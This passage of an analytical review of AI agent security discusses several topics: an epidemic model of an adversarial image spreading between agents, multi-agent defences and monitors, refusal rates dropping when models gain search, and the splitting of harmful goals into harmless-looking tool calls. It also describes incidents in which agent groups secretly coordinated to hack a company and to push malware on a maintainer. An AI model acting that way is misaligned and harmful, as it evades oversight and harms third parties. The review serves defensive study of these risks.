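If 100 of 1,000 agents carry the image, with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, about 10 of them lose it in the next round. Another 36 agents are expected to pick it up (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 2 = 0.036 of all agents), which brings the number of carriers to 126. If α is 0.9, about 113 of them behave harmfully. The share of carriers eventually levels off at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% here.

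The infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Early on, almost every agent that a carrier meets is clean, and the carrier asks the question half the time, so it creates about β/2 new carriers per round. The infection can't keep going if γ, the carrier's chance of losing the image each round, is at least that high. With β at 0.8, γ would have to be at least 40%.

In simulations of 256 agents that began with one carrier, 88–94% of agents had behaved harmfully at least once by round 16, and almost all had by round 24. Ordinary injected text, whether in a prompt or written on an image, infected no agents. Shrinking the album from ten images to two slowed the spread because agents lost the infecting image sooner. By round 16, 44–56% of agents were behaving harmfully, compared with 78–90% with the larger album.

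The team also ran about a million agents, and nearly all were infected within 32 rounds. That run began with 1,024 carriers to save computing time, although the paper's opening figure describes it as starting from one. Because the early spread is exponential, starting from one would add only about 14 rounds by the paper's formula, if every transmission succeeded and no agent recovered.

Real systems may not meet several of the model's assumptions. It pairs agents at random, while a company's agents usually talk to a few fixed partners. Fixed partners could slow an infection, or speed it up if one agent talks to all the others. The model also keeps β and γ constant. In some runs with weaker alterations, the image kept spreading but agents stopped producing the harmful sentence, so α can change too. The attacker had access to the internals of the agents' small open models and to sample conversations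 from a similar system. The attack also worked on a population split between two models, but the attacker had designed the image for both.

We can therefore infer little about any real product from the exact speed. The condition for dying out is more useful, because it gives defenders two things to measure and a target to meet. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets that target.

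### Defences for groups of agents

AutoDefense, by Zeng and colleagues (2024), divides the filtering of harmful content among several agents. According to *Safety at Scale*, its test data consisted of harmful prompts, known jailbreaks and a standard set of general instructions. This data can be used to test whether a team of agents protects a model from harmful requests, but not whether the team can stop an attack from spreading between agents.

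PsySafe, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), addresses the problem more directly. It uses ideas from psychology and gives some agents special roles to keep the group's behaviour safe. The researchers tested it on groups built with Camel and AutoGen. The survey gives no success rates for either defence.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built *TrinityGuard*, a tool for testing and monitoring whole systems of agents, and tried it on several example systems. It covers 20 risks, of which 8 concern single agents, 6 communication between agents and 6 the system as a whole. The communication risks include malicious messages that spread, amplified misinformation and message tampering. Before a company deploys its agents, the tool can send false messages between them, poison their memories or impersonate a trusted agent. During normal use, monitoring agents watch the messages and raise alerts. A language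 model decides whether each response is safe, so an attack would go unreported if the model mistook an unsafe response for a safe one.

TrinityGuard's score for each communication risk is the average pass rate across the channels between agents. A system with 20 channels still scores 95% if one channel fails every test and the rest pass, but a self-copying message may need only that one channel to spread. The list of failed tests is therefore more useful than the score.

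Defenders have less evidence about these attacks than about attacks on single agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that had tested attacks and released their code or data. Most of the attacks were on single agents, and complex multi-agent systems and long-running threats received less attention. Requiring public code or data may have excluded some relevant work.

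## How agent safety differs from the safety of a single model

Most of the models in these attacks had already gone through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Safety at Scale* argues that an agent needs more than this. Its agent chapter opens by claiming that an agent has a much larger "attack surface" than the model inside it, meaning that attackers have more ways in. One of the open challenges at the end of the survey is headed "Agent Vulnerabilities Grow with Their Abilities".

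### The argument in steps

The survey's authors never set out their argument in order, but it probably goes like this:

1. An agent reads content from people other than its user. (survey)
2. It keeps records that affect later tasks. (survey)
3. It acts on the world instead of only producing text. (survey)
4. It can influence other agents. (survey)
5. Each of these gives harm a route that doesn't exist for a model answering a single question. (partly a reconstruction, because the survey makes the point about tools, data and surroundings together)
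6. The usual tests of a model, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, don't cover these routes. (reconstruction)
7. So a model can pass its safety tests while an agent that uses it is unsafe. (reconstruction)

"Safety at Scale" calls traditional safety tests inadequate because agents that keep learning may change in ways nobody foresaw.

The claim about tests is the weakest step, because researchers can test a bare model for some of these problems. They can paste a poisoned email into its input and see what it tries to do, which is roughly how *InjecAgent* works. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates attacks that need only a single exchange with a model from those that need a complete agent with realistic tools. The second group includes code injection and sandbox escape, in which an agent breaks out of its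 restricted environment. The review counts only three papers on code injection and two on sandbox escape, perhaps because these attacks are much harder to set up.

### Do vulnerabilities grow with abilities?

An assistant gains abilities when its company gives it a new tool or replaces its model with a smarter one. The survey's heading could refer to either.

Ma's team cites one paper for the claim, *Agent Smith*, which is about an infectious image. The paper offers some evidence about added parts, since the infection spread faster among agents that could store more images in memory, but little about smarter models.

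Other tests of smarter models have mixed results. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) tested attacks delivered through the responses from an agent's tools. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 resisted information leaks and planted instructions better than smaller ones. But attacks that forced a particular output worked better on larger models, with success rates of up to 34.7% on GPT-4. The 2026 competition found only a weak link between a model's ability and its vulnerability. The heading's claim is therefore plausible for added tools and memory, but not established for smarter models.

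### The same models with and without search

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model's safety carries over to an agent. They compared four small open models and GPT-4o-mini, each on its own, with agents built on the same models that could search Wikipedia or the web. These agents are very simple, but *Awesome Agent Security*, a research group's list of papers, also counts retrieval-augmented generation among the simplest agents.

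They used two tests of bias and two of harmful requests. They also tested "uncensored" copies of the open models, which other people had edited to remove the tendency to refuse. Nobody planted anything in the search results.

The table shows the average refusal rate of the four open models. The agent is one of the team's two web-search agents. The safety reminder was an instruction to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check the answer afterwards.

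| Test | Model alone | With web search | With search and safety reminder | Uncensored model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 90% | 59% | 74% | 64% |
| AIR-Bench (bias) | 78% | 51% | 58% | 37% |
| XSTest (harm) | 97% | 75% | 84% | 52% |
| SafeArena (harm) | 87% | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Refusals fell on every test, and the reminder reversed only part of the drop. The grades for safe answers also fell, from 4.90 to 4.55 out of 5 on XSTest and from 4.53 to 3.74 on SafeArena. These grades matter because refusing less isn't always worse, since a model can also give a good answer to a loaded question.

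According to the abstract, these agents often behaved more unsafely than uncensored models. That is true mainly of the bias tests. Without the reminder, agents refused less often than the uncensored models in 14 of 24 bias comparisons and in none of the 24 harm comparisons. The bias result is also less alarming than it sounds, because the editing used to uncensor the models barely worked in some cases. The uncensored Mistral model still refused 93% of the BBQ requests, compared with 95% for the normal one.

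Yu's team then varied how a Llama model searched Wikipedia. A single retrieved document caused most of the drop in safety. Retrieving more documents reduced safety only slightly further, and retrieving more relevant ones didn't restore the original level. The team suggests that the search results may make the model treat a request as a summarising job, or that instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety training. Adding a search tool introduced both the results and the instructions, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

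This is good evidence that a model's refusals can weaken when it becomes part of an agent, even without an attacker. The evidence is weaker for today's best models because the largest Gemma model had only 27 billion parameters. Larger Gemma models were generally safer than small ones, but they also lost some safety as agents. The main experiments graded written answers, so they didn't measure harm from actions.

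Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, make the stronger claim that memory, web access and other added parts make agents much easier to attack than isolated models. They attacked popular commercial agents with methods that required no knowledge of machine learning. They describe these attacks as illustrative, and we can't determine from successful examples alone how much each added part raises the risk.

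### Would a more robust model solve the problem?

A sceptic could reply that most of these are model failures with larger consequences. A chatbot can also mistake a stranger's text for an order, but it can't send anyone a bank statement. On this view, agent safety is not a separate subject, and companies need a model that doesn't make the mistake.

Ma's team notes that attackers can adapt most attacks on standalone models to target agents. The wide range of results in the 2026 competition suggests that more robust models help a great deal. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many turns, records no successful prompt injections against Claude 4.5.

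But the same model failed 73.3% of the time when the attacker broke a harmful goal into a series of tool calls that each looked harmless. A smarter model might notice the pattern if it could see the whole series, but often it sees only one harmless piece, which even a model with good judgement would have no reason to refuse. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a hacking group that divided a campaign among several sub-agents to get past a model's safeguards (*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*).

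The model can also lack the necessary information in simpler cases. Suppose a thief takes over the plumber's email account and sends the assistant a new bank account number. The message comes from the right address and concerns a real bill, so even a careful person might pay it. A spending limit, or a rule that the user must confirm any new account by phone, would reduce the loss. These safeguards belong in the software and the company's procedures. A hospital's decision to let all users share one memory and a company's decision to install a tool without reading its code are also matters of software and procedure.

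The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats agent security as a responsibility shared by model developers, companies that deploy agents, tool providers, and users. This seems right to me, because a developer can improve a model's judgement but usually doesn't decide which inbox or bank account the model can access.

Often a failure can't be attributed to the model alone or the system alone. A better model that ignored the stranger's email would have prevented the harm, and so would denying the assistant access to bank statements. The restriction is easier to check, because a person can read a list of permissions but can't test every email a model might receive. The better model keeps the assistant more useful. Restrictions also can't replace a good model, because an assistant that can send email at all needs some judgement about which emails to send.

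### Agents as a sixth kind of model

"Safety at Scale" describes threats to agents as distinct, but it classifies agents as a sixth category of model and sorts the papers on them into attacks and defences, as it does for the other five. But an agent isn't a kind of model. An email assistant, for example, contains a language model, and the survey covers most attacks on that model in another chapter.

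"Safety at Scale" adjusts its classification scheme slightly for agents. Its table on vision models groups attacks mainly by how much access the attacker has to the model, and lists the target models in another column. The agent tables usually group attacks by the part or type of agent under attack, and have no column for target models. This grouping works well for attacks on memory or tools, but the tables don't show which model the researchers attacked, which can make a large difference to the result. The scheme also has no obvious place for a weakness that isn't an attack, such as giving an assistant access to more than it needs.

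Other surveys start from the whole agent. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025), by Hang Su and colleagues, traces risks to an agent's perception, cognition, memory and action. (Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University co-wrote both this survey and *Safety at Scale*.) These parts are more useful as stages of an attack than as separate categories. For example, a stranger's email enters through perception, changes the assistant's plan, may stay in its memory and does harm through an action. Someone using this scheme could ask at which stage to stop the attack.

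Ling and colleagues also organise their 2026 review around the whole system. This makes it easier to borrow from ordinary computer security, which has long dealt with trust boundaries (where untrusted data enters a system) and containment (limiting what a compromised part can reach).

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) probably overstates how much the risks of agents differ from those in traditional AI safety and conventional software security. Excessive permissions are an old problem in software, and jailbreaks are a familiar problem for chatbots. The new difficulty is that an agent combines them, because a model that takes instructions in ordinary language, and whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, now controls software with real privileges.

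### Harm without an attacker

An assistant can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. If a user asks it to tidy their inbox, it might delete the only email containing the plumber's quote. Engineers often use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. *Safety at Scale* uses "agent safety" for both, but it is divided into attacks and defences, so accidents have no heading.

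"Safety at Scale" therefore puts some work on accidents under unexpected headings. For example, it lists studies of robots' ordinary mistakes among the attacks. One of its defences for robots, GPSR, helps them recover from three common types of failure, whether or not an attacker caused them.

ToolEmu, a benchmark from 2023, has 144 test cases and 36 tools. A language model simulates the tools, so researchers can see an agent attempt a dangerous action without real consequences. This makes tests easy to build, but a simulated bank may not respond as a real one would. OpenAgentSafety, from 2025, has more than 350 tasks in eight categories of risk, and the survey lists it among the benchmarks that use real tools or environments. Its tasks take several turns and include adversarial intent, so it measures more than accidents.

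An attack success rate doesn't measure accidents, because they involve no attack. A user would also want to know how often an agent makes serious mistakes in normal use. If an assistant makes one in every 1,000 actions and takes 20 actions a day, the user can expect a serious mistake about every 50 days.

Restrictions on an agent can prevent harm that filters for malicious text would miss. If an assistant can't permanently delete email, it can't do so by mistake or on a stranger's instructions, while a filter would help only against the stranger's instructions.

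### Agents as attackers and guards

The survey's examples of agentic attacks include a 2024 study in which Fang and colleagues gave agents a browser and documents to read, and the agents found and exploited weaknesses in websites by themselves. In HPTSA, also from 2024, a planning agent sends specialised sub-agents to look for flaws that nobody has yet discovered or fixed.

If a criminal uses an agent to cause harm, the agent is doing what its user wants. Making it resistant to injected text wouldn't prevent the harm, and might help the criminal by making the agent harder to disrupt. The useful protections are the model's refusal to take part, the developer's monitoring and the victim's security. A single "agent safety" score that combined this problem with prompt injection would be hard to interpret.

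Two of the incidents Anderson describes fit this part of the survey better than the parts on agents as targets. In one, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In the other, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. Anderson concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. This extends the argument about models, because agents that each pass their tests may still be unsafe together.

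Among the guard agents, ShieldAgent turns policy documents into formal rules and checks each action against them. TrustAgent gives an agent safety knowledge before it plans, looks up regulations during planning and inspects the finished plan. Such guards may have to read text that an attacker wrote, which makes them targets too. AegisLLM's agents improve their own defensive prompts by reflecting on their results. Ma's team is rightly cautious about self-reflection, citing a study in which models that tried to correct themselves sometimes abandoned right answers and added errors to code.

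### Measuring the safety of an agent

Several of the survey's open challenges are about testing. Under the heading "Attack Success Rate Is Not All We Need", Ma and co-authors point out that attack success rate doesn't measure how serious a failure is or whether the system can recover. This matters more for agents than for chatbots because the damage an agent can do varies so much. Suppose one attack on the email assistant works 10% of the time and costs the user £2, while another works 1% of the time and costs £2,000. The second attack succeeds less often, but its average loss per attempt is £20, 100 times the first's 20p.

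Success rates can also be hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, which depends on the range of attacks and the definition of success, and that the tests measure those quantities accurately. The definition can easily change the result. For example, the summary of a talk by Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives an attack success rate of 100% for a large public test of agents, but also reports one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Both figures can be right if the 100% counts every agent or challenge that attackers broke at least once.

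Ma's team also warns that developers can train on fixed, public tests, which then make models look safer than they are. They suggest publishing a procedure for generating test cases instead of the cases themselves. In AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark the paper lists, coding agents read papers about defences, study the code and write attacks to break them. If agents get good at this, adapting an attack to a new defence will no longer require an expert, which makes replacing fixed tests more urgent.

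*Safety at Scale* suggests that agents may be easier to evaluate than chatbots in one respect, because a tester can limit them to a fixed set of actions. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes interpretation, but anyone can check whether an agent sent a bank statement. The results from *AgentLAB* show the limit of this approach, since a test that scored each tool call separately would miss an attack made up of harmless-looking calls. Testers also need to look at the whole sequence and what it changed.

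SafeEvalAgent, a later paper by Yixu Wang, Ma and colleagues, is about safety evaluation that its title calls "agentic and self-evolving", which fits the survey's advice against fixed tests. But according to the title, the evaluation is of language models, so the agent runs the tests. To test other agents in the same way, researchers would also have to give them working tools, a memory that lasts between tasks and something they could damage.
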